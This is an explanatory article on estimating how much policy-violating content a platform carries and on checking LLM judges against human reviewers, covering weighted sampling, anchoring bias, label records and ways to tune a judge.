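Pinterest has used most of these methods together every day for more than a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), who built the system as Pinterest employees, describe it in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. The system estimates prevalence, the share of a day's views that went to content breaking a particular policy. A post with 10,000 views therefore counts 10,000 times as much as a post with one.

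Violations are so rare that a plain random sample would contain few of them. Pinterest's existing safety models give posts a risk score, and the chance of drawing a post is proportional to its views multiplied by that score. A small constant is added to the score so that every post can be drawn. Posts without a score get a typical one so that new content is included.

If two posts have the same number of views and scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the first is about nine times as likely to enter the sample, but it counts for about a ninth as much when it does. The score therefore affects which posts the system examines without biasing the estimate. To calculate the estimate, Pinterest divides each sampled post's views by its probability of selection, adds up the results for the violating posts, and divides that total by the total for all sampled posts.

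In three policy areas, sampling posts by risk score as well as views made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample as sampling by views alone. Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. When Dobi and colleagues raised the score to the fourth power in a simulation, the confidence interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. Violations made up a fifth of the sample, but a few posts with tiny chances of selection received very large weights and dominated the estimate. Deliberately degrading the risk score did less harm, widening the interval by 63% and leaving the estimate within 0.3% of the true value on average.

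A language model then labels the sampled posts, between 10,000 and 100,000 a day for each policy in the examples given. Before a new measurement goes live, Pinterest tests the model on a golden set and compares its results with the majority vote of three human reviewers. Once it is live, people label a random subset of the daily sample.

This validation subsample uses the same sampling design and weights because the model may make more mistakes on widely viewed or risky posts than on others. A set of posts chosen for convenience would then give the wrong r and f for the views that Pinterest is trying to measure.

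Pinterest worries most about false positives. If 1,000 of a million views go to violating content, a model with 90% sensitivity catches 900 of them. With a false positive rate of only 0.1%, it also flags 999 of the 999,000 acceptable views. Measured prevalence is then 0.19% instead of the true 0.10%, which is 90% too high. Missed violations matter much less, because missing a tenth of them lowers the figure by at most a tenth. Pinterest therefore writes its prompts to minimise false positives, provided that sensitivity stays high enough.

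At a rate of 0.1%, reviewers would have to check about 10,000 acceptable posts to find ten false positives. This is one reason Pinterest applies the Rogan–Gladen correction only when f reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the model's bias is nearly as large as the smallest change the team needs to detect.

A sudden rise in prevalence may also come from labelling errors, which tend to push the figure up. The system relabels the same posts, and policy experts adjudicate those labelled as violations that affect the estimate most. The experts usually find that the false positives are borderline posts rather than harmless ones, and use these posts to tighten the prompt.

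Dobi and colleagues also report that, measured against expert labels, the majority vote of three human reviewers scored about 3 F1 points higher than a single reviewer in both policy areas tested. This is a reason not to treat one reviewer's decision as the truth.

Pinterest keeps the actual prevalence and error rates secret, so outsiders can't check how accurate the system is. It also doesn't test the combined role, because its labels never lead to the removal of a post and the people who validate them don't decide cases. A platform could still use the same design to draw audit samples for reviewers who do both jobs, and would have reason to, because Pinterest found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed user reports.

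### How many human ratings to buy

In Kim's two-stage design, the judge rates every case and people rate a sample drawn with known probabilities. Kim treats the human ratings as the quantity to be measured and the judge's ratings as extra information about them, and gives a way to calculate the sample size.

Her estimator starts with the judge's ratings for all cases and corrects them using the weighted differences between the judge's and reviewers' ratings in the human sample. Suppose a judge flags 500 of 10,000 posts, and reviewers label a random 500 of the 10,000. They find 8 posts that the judge wrongly flagged and 3 violations that it missed. Each sampled post represents 20, so the estimate is 500 − 160 + 60 = 400 violations, or 4%. A poor judge makes the estimate less precise, but the method remains valid because the organisation itself set the probabilities of selection.

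To plan a study, the organisation first works out how many human ratings it would need if it had no judge. Kim calls this number n*. It then needs R², the squared correlation between human ratings and what the judge's ratings predict, which usually comes from a pilot study. If the judge rates N cases, her equation can be rearranged to give the number of human ratings:

n = N / [1 + (N / n* − 1) / (1 − R²)]

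With n* = 200, R² = 0.7 and 2,000 judge ratings, 65 human ratings are enough. Adding more judge ratings has diminishing returns, and the number of human ratings needed, n, can't fall below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here. If R² is zero, the organisation still needs all 200 human ratings and loses only the cost of running the judge.

Kim can be more optimistic than Choi and colleagues about the same kind of judge because the two methods use human labels differently. The method Choi and colleagues tested uses them only to estimate the judge's error rates, and bases the final figure on the judge's verdicts. Kim's estimator also uses the human labels directly.

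The savings may still be modest in moderation, where violations are rare. The judge in the Rogan–Gladen example, with 90% sensitivity and a 2% false positive rate, has an R² of only about 0.54, because nearly four in ten of its flags are wrong. A platform that would need 1,000 human labels without the judge would still need at least 460 with it.

Kim also shows how to allocate human ratings across groups of cases. In one example there are two groups of 500 cases, with an R² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The plan that matches the precision of 200 human ratings with the fewest ratings takes 33 from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in all. Taking 150 from the first and 45 from the second gives the same precision but requires 195 ratings.

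Much of that difference comes from how bad the second plan is. By the same formula, rating an equal share of each group would take about 102 ratings, only 8 more than the best plan. Across the combinations Kim tried, the best plan saved at most 12.9% over equal shares, and barely 2% when the judge's reliability differed less between the groups. An organisation that doesn't know which groups its judge rates less reliably would lose little by sampling equal shares.

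The design can also use the decisions reviewers make in their ordinary work. Escalated cases are selected with probability 1, so reviewers' decisions on them can enter the estimate with a weight of 1, provided that they were made independently. However, Kim's results come from formulas and numerical examples, and she has not tried the design on a working team. She also assumes one human rater whose ratings are correct, and warns that if a pilot study overestimates R², an organisation will buy too few ratings.

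### Auditing passes and fails separately

A random audit will contain few of the judge's rarer verdicts. If a judge removes 2% of posts, an audit of 300 posts will include about 6 removals, too few to tell whether it removes posts fairly. An organisation can solve this by sampling each verdict separately.

In November 2026, *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) compared an automated judge's decisions with human labels on a benchmark that tests AI agents on everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting messages and web pages. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, decided whether each agent had met criteria for correctness and safety. Human annotators graded a sample of 290 of these decisions, stratified by verdict and type of criterion, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Of these, 278 received a usable human label, though some labels came from only one annotator.

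The judge agreed with the annotators on 250 of the 278, or 89.9% (kappa 0.75). The annotators confirmed 94% of its passes (186 of 198) but only 80% of its fails (64 of 80). On safety criteria, they confirmed 81 of 84 passes but only 10 of 17 fails. A platform whose moderation judge had a similar record would have good reason to let a person check its removals before they took effect.

These counts don't give the judge's sensitivity on the full benchmark. The annotators failed 13 safety decisions in the sample, and the judge had failed 10 of those (77%). But fails made up 17% of the safety decisions in the sample and only about 6% in the benchmark, so the sample contains too few passes, which is where missed failures are found.

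Weighting the reviewed decisions to match the benchmark changes the estimates of the judge's errors. Out of 1,000 safety decisions, the judge would pass about 940 and fail 60. If 3 in 84 passes are wrong, it misses about 34 failures. If 10 in 17 fails are right, it catches about 35. Its sensitivity is then close to 50%, even though it agrees with the annotators on about 94% of decisions.

That estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only three wrong passes. Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in medical studies. In their example, changing one patient's result reduced the missed cases from two to one and raised the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. For the ShellBench judge, 3 errors in 84 passes are compatible with an error rate among passes of about 1% to 10%, which would put its sensitivity on safety anywhere from below 30% to above 80%. Annotators would have to check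 several hundred more passes to narrow that range.

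## Recording a decision that can also serve as a label

An audit measures the judge fairly only if reviewers reach their answers without the judge's help. Yet many review tools show reviewers the judge's verdict first and have them confirm or change it. Dietz, in *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, argues that labels collected this way can hide the judge's errors.

### The contamination loop

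Suppose an automated judge gives verdicts on 1,000 posts and gets 100 wrong. Assume for simplicity that a reviewer working unaided would get every post right. But her screen shows each verdict before she has formed her own view, and in 60 of the 100 wrong cases she finds the verdict plausible and accepts it.

The forum stores the reviewer's 1,000 decisions as labels. The automated judge agrees with 960 of them, including 60 where she accepted its error, so its error rate appears to be 4% instead of 10%.

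The forum then uses the same labels to adjust the judge. Engineers can fix the 40 errors she caught, but the other 60 are labeled as correct. If the adjustment worked perfectly, the new judge would match every label and score 100%, but it would still decide 60 posts wrongly. The reviewer then sees the new judge's verdicts on her screen again.

Dietz calls this uncritical acceptance of a model's labels the rubber-stamp effect. She attributes it to anchoring and adds that people rely too much on the model's proposal when they are overburdened or short of time. She is most critical of tools that feed reviewers' corrections back to the judge as examples, because the bias then enters the data meant to remove it.

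### How strongly a suggestion pulls

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara measured the effect in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), using an experiment with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations. Most of the work concerned 200 quotes from conversations in New York about health and vaccine decisions during the pandemic. Five people read each quote and chose from 20 labels, such as "Getting back to normal" as a motive for vaccination. A label counted if at least three of the five chose it.

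One group worked unaided. Three others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, which appeared as a line of text for one group, as a line that named AI as the source for another, and as options already highlighted on the screen for the third.

GPT-4's suggestions did not save annotators time. Unaided annotators took 54 seconds per quote on average, and those with suggestions took between 66 and 79 seconds. Part of the difference may come from an extra question that asked the aided annotators to rate the suggestions.

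The labels, however, moved much closer to the model's. Without help, the majority chose on average 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed for a quote. With the suggestions on screen, the majority chose 81% to 87%, and the share rose even when AI was named as the source. The unaided group applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 quotes, while a group that saw suggestions applied it to 19.

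Schroeder and colleagues then calculated GPT-4's F1, which counts both wrong and missing labels against a model, treating the human labels as correct. GPT-4's answers were the same in both comparisons, but its average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions. For one label, on community organisations' role in health education and support, F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76.

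Taking the suggestions from a different model might not solve the problem. Meta's open model Llama 3.1 had an average F1 of 0.44 against the labels annotators made without suggestions, but 0.62 against GPT-4's labels. The two models agreed with each other more than either agreed with the annotators, so reviewers who lean towards one model's suggestions will probably raise the other's score too.

This doesn't prove that the assisted labels were worse. Agreement among the unaided annotators was only low to moderate, and a good suggestion may have reminded people of labels they would have overlooked. Annotators also failed simple comprehension checks about equally often with and without suggestions, so they had not simply stopped reading. But an organisation that had only the assisted labels could not tell whether the model's suggestions were accurate or had merely swayed the annotators.

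Annotators felt more confident when they saw GPT-4's suggestions, and they agreed with each other more. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose was 8% when they worked unaided and 38% when the screen highlighted those labels. Confidence and agreement are the usual signs of quality, so a manager could easily mistake this effect for better work. However, these were crowdworkers on a deliberately ambiguous task, and specialists may be harder to sway.

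In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) used cases with clearer answers and varied when the suggestion appeared. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three defendants and rated each one's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. They also saw assessments that the researchers had written but presented as coming from an AI system. In the third case, the assessment contradicted the testimony.

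Of the participants who judged that case before seeing the AI's assessment, 66.2% were right. Of those who judged it afterwards, 36.8% were right.

Judging first protected participants' initial answers but not their final ones. Those who had judged alone then saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or modify it. Only 43.2% then gave the right answer, which was not significantly better than the 34.2% among people who had seen the assessment from the start.

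Dietz overstates the result of this experiment by citing it as evidence that people usually agree blindly with a wrong judge. Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong assessment. Another 58 gave the right answer, and the remaining 67 rejected the assessment but retreated to "medium", so most of the people swayed by the AI's error moved only halfway. Many moderation tools offer only "violation" and "acceptable", and it is hard to know which these 67 people would have chosen.

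Seeing the AI's assessment before judging can also help. When the AI was right, 63.2% of those who saw its assessment first judged both cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged first. But this advantage disappeared in a second experiment with 260 participants, nine cases and a finer scale, while the harm from wrong assessments remained. When the testimony pointed to innocence and the AI suggested guilt, people who judged first put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, while those who saw the AI's assessment first put it at 28.

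### Effort, source and expertise

The effort of disagreeing can affect labels too. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables in company reports. When people judged a figure wrong, some groups only had to mark it as wrong, while others also had to type in the correct figure.

The typing requirement led to fewer corrections. People let more wrong figures pass but also rejected fewer right ones, so accuracy did not fall. It was 68% with the requirement and 66% without. This is still a problem for calibration, because both changes make the judge appear more accurate. A forum can avoid it by asking reviewers for a reason for every decision or for none. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group spot the errors and another write the corrections.

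Their participants caught 82% of the errors that amounted to a misspelt number, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the rules for which emissions count. Reviewers of edge cases mostly have to catch the second kind, although they presumably know their rules better than crowdworkers do. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it, which is one reason not to leave the checking to the judge's developers, who may view it favourably. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference.

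Professional expertise doesn't remove the problem. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise scored 5 out of 10, and randomly told each teacher that either a colleague or an AI grader had given the score. The page marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so a teacher could work out the fair score, which was 8 in one version and 2 in the other.

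When the score of 5 was too harsh, the teachers' own grades missed the fair score by an average of 1.39 points if the 5 came from a colleague and 1.59 points if it came from the AI. Goulas and colleagues' regression puts the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%, which is larger than the 0.20-point gap between those averages. When the score was too generous, its source made no significant difference. If moderators behave the same way, they will correct an automated judge's wrongful removals less readily than a colleague's, but grades and removals may be too different for the result to apply to moderation.

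Every participant in these last two experiments saw a suggested answer, so neither experiment shows how people would have done without one. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) compared professional radiologists' performance with and without AI predictions and found the opposite error, with radiologists giving the predictions too little weight. Having the predictions did not improve their performance on average, but having contextual information that the AI lacked did.

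Seeing the automated evaluator's verdict can shift reviewers' decisions by different amounts, and perhaps in different directions, so an organisation cannot correct its labels afterwards by subtracting a fixed amount for anchoring. It has to collect at least some labels without showing reviewers the verdict.

### The objection to unaided grading

Dietz accepts that grading before seeing any machine score is an improvement, but she objects that it leaves the reviewer without support. A reviewer who has to read a long answer, apply complicated criteria and give a single number will overlook things, and a colleague will interpret the same criteria differently. Nobody can see from the number how the reviewer reached it. The reviewer's standards may also shift during grading, as Shankar and colleagues observed in their work on criteria drift, and Dietz points out that the resulting biases are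 more than random noise. The task is also so tedious that people disengage.

This objection is strongest for the work Dietz has in mind, grading long answers written by AI systems. A moderator who chooses between two labels for a short post has an easier task. A second reviewer can also expose independent mistakes more easily than anchored ones. If two people each misjudge 10 posts in 100 for unrelated reasons, they will both misjudge about 1 post in 100. If both have seen the same wrong verdicts, they may share most of their mistakes, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

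Dietz's remedy is nugget-based evaluation, in which an expert decides which pieces of information, called nuggets, matter for a given request, instead of giving each long answer a numerical score. A language model then checks large numbers of answers for those nuggets. For the beginner who asked why her glaze keeps cracking, an expert might list two nuggets: that the glaze shrinks more than the clay as the pot cools, and that a thinner coat can help.

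A moderation team could adapt the idea by replacing "Is this spam?" with smaller factual questions. Did anyone ask for a recommendation? Does the link lead to something the poster sells? Is the reply useful without the link? The answers would then determine the verdict under the policy, and two reviewers who disagreed could see which question they had answered differently.

The method doesn't help where the policy is unclear. The model can also be wrong about whether a text contains a nugget, so someone still has to check a sample of its matches blind. Dietz is helping to develop the method, and her essay gives no figures comparing it with ordinary blind grading.

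### What the reviewer sees, and when

Some tools show reviewers the judge's verdict but have no approve button. *Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such evaluation tool from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. Reviewers see the label suggested by a first judge, with the relevant passages highlighted, and must then choose a label from the full list.

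Agreeing now takes as much effort as disagreeing, which addresses one source of bias but probably does little to reduce anchoring. The annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions as a line of text also had to select every label themselves, and their labels still shifted strongly towards the model's.

The distinction matters in Kaleidoscope because the human labels determine which judges' scores count. The tool sets up three judges for each criterion and counts a judge's scores only if its F1, averaged over the possible labels, is above 0.5. That is a low bar, since tossing a coin would score about 0.5 on a yes-or-no criterion with equal numbers of each answer. In the New York experiment, GPT-4 would have narrowly failed such a test against the unaided labels, with 0.47, and passed easily against the assisted ones, with 0.79, although Schroeder and colleagues averaged F1 slightly differently.

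Tan and colleagues tried the tool for three weeks with eight users, who reviewed about 40 outputs. The pilot tested usability and did not compare the forced choice with an approve button.

A tool can also ask for the person's answer before revealing the automated verdict. That first answer can serve as a label if the software locks it before the reveal. The final decision needs more care, because a wrong verdict can still lead people to abandon a correct first answer, as it did in the experiment by Agudo and colleagues.

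Revealing the judge's answer can still draw the reviewer's attention to something she missed. If she changes her mind, the forum should keep both answers and ask a second person, rather than assume the later answer is better. Agudo and colleagues recommend a similar order, in which the person judges first, the AI gives a second opinion, and an independent auditor or committee examines the differences. Seeing the judge's answers often might also make a reviewer's own answers more like them over the months, even if she always answers first.

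The cleanest option is never to show the verdict and to let software compare the two answers. Medical researchers who appraise published studies already work in a similar way. Two people rate each study independently against a checklist, then compare their ratings and settle the differences. A language model can take the place of one of them. For a single checklist item, such as whether a trial report explains how patients were assigned to treatments, the sequence would be:

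1. A researcher reads the report and records an answer without seeing the model's.
2. The model answers the same item from the same text and instructions.
3. Software compares the two answers and accepts them if they match.
4. If they differ, a second researcher answers the item blind, then looks at both earlier answers, without knowing which came from the model, and settles the matter.

If the researcher and the model disagree on 30 items out of 100, people give 130 blind answers instead of the 200 that two researchers would have given.

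A forum could use the same sequence for posts, but the results can understate the judge's error rate. The second person looks only at disagreements, so nobody notices the mistakes that the reviewer and the judge share. Suppose that in 1,000 posts the judge is wrong about 100 and the reviewer about 50, including 30 that both get wrong. The software finds 90 disagreements, with the judge wrong in 70 and the reviewer wrong in 20. Even if the second person settles all 90 correctly, the judge's error rate appears to be 7% instead of 10%. The forum can detect shared mistakes by also sending the second person a random sample of the agreements.

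The queue can also reveal the judge's verdict. If it contains only posts that the judge flagged as spam, the reviewer knows the verdict without seeing it. Risk scores and highlighted passages also hint at the verdict. Mixing in posts that the judge passed makes the verdict harder to guess.

Some organisations will still want to show reviewers the judge's verdict in most cases, perhaps because its highlights help them navigate long texts. They can use reviewers' answers in those cases only as decisions, and hide the verdict in a random sample of cases for measurement. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) suggested a more radical solution in an earlier version of the radiology study. They concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to weigh AI predictions correctly, it is best to give cases to either a person or the AI alone, and only rarely to a person assisted by AI.

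### A record for one case

A single stored verdict cannot preserve these distinctions, so the record needs separate fields. Suppose the craft forum has changed its spam policy so that members may link to their own paid courses only when somebody asks for a course. After the potter's kiln burns down, the forum's staff let him advertise his course for a week, and he does so in a reply to a beginner. The judge passes the post with low confidence, and it goes to a reviewer.

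She first sees only the thread and the policy, which are all the judge was given. After she records her blind answer, she sees the staff's notes on the potter and makes the final decision.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Material | The post and thread as the judge received them |
| Policy version | Spam policy, version 4, clause on members' own courses |
| Judge's verdict | Acceptable, low confidence |
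| Had the reviewer seen the verdict? | No, neither before the blind answer nor before the final decision |
| Blind answer | Violation |
| Reason for the blind answer | The link leads to the potter's own paid course, and nobody asked for one |
| Uncertainty | 85% sure; "Where did you learn this?" might count as asking for a course |
| Final decision | The post stays up |
| Reason for the final decision | One-week exception from staff after the fire |
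| Label for the judge | Violation, after a second reviewer gave the same blind answer |

If the forum had stored only "the post stays up", the judge's wrong verdict would have counted as correct. Someone might even have added the post to the prompt as an example of acceptable promotion.

The reviewer fills in only five of these ten fields, and in most cases the final decision repeats the blind answer. Software can record the material, the policy version, the judge's verdict and whether the reviewer had seen that verdict. It should take the last of these from the log of what appeared on her screen, because she may not remember. If old records lack this information, it is safest to assume that the reviewer had seen the verdict and not to use those labels to measure the judge.

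The reviewer should record how confident she is before she sees any suggestion, since Schroeder and colleagues found that suggestions raise people's confidence. Her recorded confidence of 85% then helps the policy team tell a close call from a plain error by the judge. The recorded policy version lets the team find every label that a later change to the clause may have made out of date.

### When the decision and the label should differ

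One way to tell whether a decision can serve as a label is to ask whether the reviewer would have made the same decision if a stranger had posted the same words in the same thread. She would have for most posts, but not for the potter's advertisement, because the exception applied only to him and lasted a week.

The decision and the label should also differ when the reviewer has information that is unavailable to the judge. Suppose a member writes "I'm going to kill you" under another member's photograph of a broken vase. The second member tells the moderators that they are sisters and that the comment is a joke. The comment can stay, but its text alone doesn't show that it is harmless. The correct label may be "cannot tell from the text", and the forum should allow that answer, because forcing a choice would train the judge to guess. Withholding the sister's message from the reviewer would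 keep the decision and the label the same, but it would make the decision worse.

Some decisions are temporary. The forum may hide a post that accuses a named shop of fraud while the forum's owner takes legal advice. The decision is "hidden", but the label should stay empty until someone determines whether the post breaks a rule.

A post can also change between the judge's verdict and the reviewer's decision. If a member removes a forbidden link after a warning, the reviewer can leave the edited post up, but the label for the version the judge received is still "violation". Identical posts should also have the same label even when the penalties differ, as when a newcomer may get a warning and a repeat offender a ban.

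But exceptions can hide a disagreement with the policy. If reviewers have allowed twenty members to link to their courses because the link answered a question, the reason is no longer about those members. The forum can find such patterns by counting the recorded reasons, and its policy team should then decide whether to change the rule.

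## Changing the judge on the basis of reviewers' decisions

Adjusting the judge every time its verdict differs from a reviewer's blind answer can make the judge worse. The reviewer may have made the mistake, the rule may be unclear, or the rules may not cover the case.

### Sorting the disagreements

The craft forum lets members link to their own paid courses only when somebody asks for one. Four disagreements between the reviewer and the judge in cases under this rule might each need a different fix.

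| Cause | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Judge error | The judge passes an advertisement for a course that nobody asked for | Change the judge, then check that the change has not caused errors elsewhere |
| Reviewer error | The reviewer overlooks a request for a course earlier in the thread and calls the reply spam | Correct the label and the decision, and leave the judge alone |
| Unclear rule | A beginner asks "Where did you learn this?" and the potter links to his course | Reword the rule, then label the affected posts again |
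| New kind of case | A member offers a chatbot that answers glaze questions and charges after the tenth | Decide whether to write a new rule, and send such posts to reviewers until then |

When the judge and a reviewer disagree, a second reviewer's blind answer helps identify the cause in most cases. If she agrees with the judge, the first reviewer probably slipped. If she agrees with the first reviewer and cites the same clause, the judge is probably wrong. If the two reviewers differ and both can point to wording that supports them, the rule is unclear. If neither can find a clause that fits, the case is new. Because two reviewers can share a misreading, the policy team should also check some of the apparent judge errors.

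When the judge and the reviewers disagree, either may be right. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* is a 2026 study of a judge that checked whether AI-written database queries matched people's questions. Two experts re-examined 234 queries, mostly ones the judge had flagged, and found that 148 of the flags were wrong.

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI systems answer questions about the news, reports a different result. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had marked false and other experts had marked true. They concluded that in 60% of cases the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. If the fact-checkers could see the judge's verdict, anchoring may have raised that figure.

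Even a few reviewer errors can make a good judge look poor. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts break the rules, and the judge catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 18 of the other 900. Reviewers label 95% of each kind correctly, so they mark 95 real violations and 45 acceptable posts as violations. The judge flags only about 86 of those 140 posts, so its sensitivity appears to be 62% instead of 90%. Engineers who tune the judge to fit these labels will train it to repeat the reviewers' mistakes.

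Choi and colleagues show how to correct for this when the reviewers' error rates are known. The correction assumes that the judge and the reviewers make mistakes independently, which is unlikely if reviewers have seen the judge's verdicts.

A label can also be wrong because software recorded a reviewer's correct decision incorrectly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes software that imported contract reviewers' decisions and labelled a clause acceptable whenever a certain piece of text was missing from the record. One clause labelled this way lacked legally required tax terms. A program that automatically rewrote the contract-checking model's prompt then deleted the correct tax rules from it, because the model agreed better with the faulty label without them.

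Grouping disagreements by cause can save a lot of work. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a judge and a human annotator disagreed on 102 of 521 details in bibliographic references. Two patterns explained 66 of these. In one, the annotator followed a guideline that counted related publication types as a partial match, while the judge was stricter. A team that read the 102 cases one by one might have made dozens of small changes when two would address most of the disagreements.

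Reviewers' written reasons help identify unclear rules. The experts in NewsBench often disagreed about whether a claim was true, but their notes showed that they mostly agreed on the facts and disagreed on how strictly to read the wording. For example, they could reasonably differ on how much evidence a claim about "most states" needed, and changing the judge cannot settle that question for them.

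### Ways to change the judge

Rewording the judge's rules is the easiest change to read and undo, and it can affect every case the judge decides. But the new wording may not have the intended effect. Wahi tried to improve a judge that rated the code in 54 software directories from 1 to 5. At first, the judge's score matched the reference score exactly for 25 of them. Over four more rounds, he tightened the definitions, capped the scores for certain defects and added verification steps, but the judge never matched more than 25.

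In the last round, he kept the scoring rules the same but had the judge write its reasons before its score instead of after. The judge then matched 28. A language model produces its answer in sequence, so a score that comes first can't be based on the reasons written after it.

This change takes little effort and is worth trying, but the evidence for it is limited. The gain was five directories over the previous round and three over the starting point, and Wahi ran each version only once. People scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to match their scores scored the rest.

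Worked examples in the prompt can show how a rule applies to a borderline case when a general description would be clumsy. However, the judge may apply an example too widely. If the forum adds an example of a helpful answer that contains a permitted link, the judge may start to pass any advertisement that opens with a sentence of advice.

Changing the confidence threshold changes which cases people decide, but not the judge's verdicts. In the queue of 10,000 cases described earlier, the judge made 190 errors among the 9,500 cases it decided alone. Suppose 60 of those errors are among the 1,000 cases where it was least confident. Escalating these cases would let reviewers catch the 60 errors, but it would triple their caseload from 500 to 1,500 and leave the other 130 errors uncaught. Any change to the prompt or model can shift the judge's confidence, so the organisation has to recheck the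 threshold afterwards.

A different model may suit a particular task better. Wilde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to judge the quality of sources, Claude Opus 4.6 to judge neutrality and GPT-5.4 to judge which way a biased answer leaned. They chose these models partly by how well they performed on labelled cases. However, switching models can change verdicts of every kind at once, including those nobody had complained about.

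Retraining can teach a model patterns that reviewers recognise but can't put into words. But it usually needs far more labels than the other methods, and engineers can't reverse one lesson by deleting a sentence. In *MemAlign*, its announcement of an alternative method, the data software company Databricks calls retraining slow and expensive, and hand-written prompts brittle. Databricks has an interest in that comparison, but the difference in the number of labels is real.

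### Separate cases for tuning and testing

Engineers keep a change because it improves the judge's score on the cases they are looking at. Some of that improvement will be luck. Suppose a team tests 20 prompts on 100 cases, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 80%. If the prompts make unrelated errors, the best of them will score about 87% on average. On fresh cases it would fall back to 80%. Real prompts tend to make many of the same errors, so the effect is usually smaller, but it grows with the number of versions the team tries.

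Wahi's judge reached 80% agreement on the 15 directories used to tune it (12 of 15), but only 52% on all 54 (28 of 54). If the 15 were among the 54, the judge agreed on only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Part of the gap may come from the labels on those 39, which a model made.

The usual solution is to divide the labelled cases into three groups before any tuning begins. Engineers read the tuning cases and revise the judge's prompt to address them. They use the validation cases to choose between versions, and open the test cases only to measure the chosen version. If they study that version's mistakes on the test cases and revise the prompt again, those cases have become tuning cases and the organisation needs new test cases, which the weekly audit sample can supply.

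Related cases have to stay in the same group. *VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of replies to messages about self-harm, leaves out the 30 messages used to fit its judges and 18 others that came from the same original posts. On a forum, related cases could include copies of one advertisement or replies in one thread.

### Fixing the standard before fitting the judge

Even a clean test is of little use if the standard changes to suit the judge. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, address this by finishing the rules before they adjust the judge. They work at Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, and the same five people wrote *NewsBench*, which applies the method to news. The two papers share many of their results, so they are not independent evidence. The method has five steps:

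1. Senior experts explain in interviews how they evaluate particular AI answers, and a small group at the company drafts standards from the interviews.
2. Other experts apply the draft to real answers without seeing each other's ratings. The company revises the wording until they agree well enough.
3. A largely separate group of experts labels a golden set, and a senior expert settles disagreements.
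4. The company freezes the standards. An AI coding tool then proposes changes to the judge's instructions, starting with the standards on which the judge agrees least with the experts, and a person inspects each round.
5. The company tests the judge on cases that it has not used for tuning.

The second step raised experts' agreement when sorting sources into six types, such as scholarly or commercial, from 0.74 under the first guidelines to 0.82 under the revised ones. These figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for agreement expected by chance. The company aims for at least 0.67.

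On the test cases, the judge's F1 against the experts' final labels was 0.81 for source type and 0.86 for neutrality, weighting each category by its number of cases. For factual claims, the judge's F1 was 0.75, but the experts' agreement with each other was only 0.39, so a low score there may be due to unreliable labels as much as to the judge's errors.

Goldfarb and colleagues also compared their source judge with judges that two AI coding tools had built without expert guidance. Kappa for agreement with the experts about which sources were bad was 0.79 for the guided judge and 0.30 and 0.03 for the other two. They take this as evidence that capable models can't replace expert reasoning. But the unguided tools had received neither the experts' definition of a bad source nor any of their labels. The comparison shows that a judge needs to be given the standard, and a short written definition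 might have been enough to do that.

Freezing the standards seems to conflict with criteria drift, since people discover some of their standards only by grading. The second step partly addresses this by having the experts grade real answers first. Moderators will still meet new kinds of cases, so a platform could freeze its policy for one round of tuning and collect proposed changes for the next version.

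However, individual labels should remain open to correction. A judge that perfectly matched the NewsBench experts would have passed many claims that senior fact-checkers considered false or doubtful. But if the organisation rechecks only the labels that differ from the judge's verdicts, any corrections will move the labels closer to the judge, so it should also recheck a random sample of the labels that match.

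Neither paper tests the combined role. The experts labelled answers for an evaluation, and no user was waiting for their decision.

### Turning reviewers' comments into instructions

Most organisations have fewer labels and no panel of senior experts. For VEILED-SH, Tan and colleagues, a team led by researchers at GovTech in Singapore, had three peer supporters and three clinicians label the same 30 messages. The labels recorded what the writer was going through, why they were writing and what kinds of reply would be suitable. On average, two peer supporters' labels for a message overlapped by only about half, so the team fitted a separate judge to each practitioner.

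They compared six methods. They fitted each one on 24 messages and tested it on the other 6, and did this five times so that each message was used for testing once. The scores below are average F1 against the practitioners' labels.

| Method | Peer supporters | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the labels of the most similar message | 0.520 | 0.514 |
| Label definitions only | 0.632 | 0.600 |
| Definitions and up to four worked examples | 0.639 | 0.671 |
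| GEPA, which rewrites the instructions | 0.623 | 0.604 |
| MemAlign, which stores guidelines and examples | 0.659 | 0.704 |
| MemAlign with two judges in sequence | 0.687 | 0.658 |

According to Databricks, MemAlign builds two kinds of memory from people's written comments on a judge's answers. A language model turns the comments into general guidelines, and the software stores particular cases as examples. For each new message, the VEILED-SH judges could draw on the five most similar stored cases.

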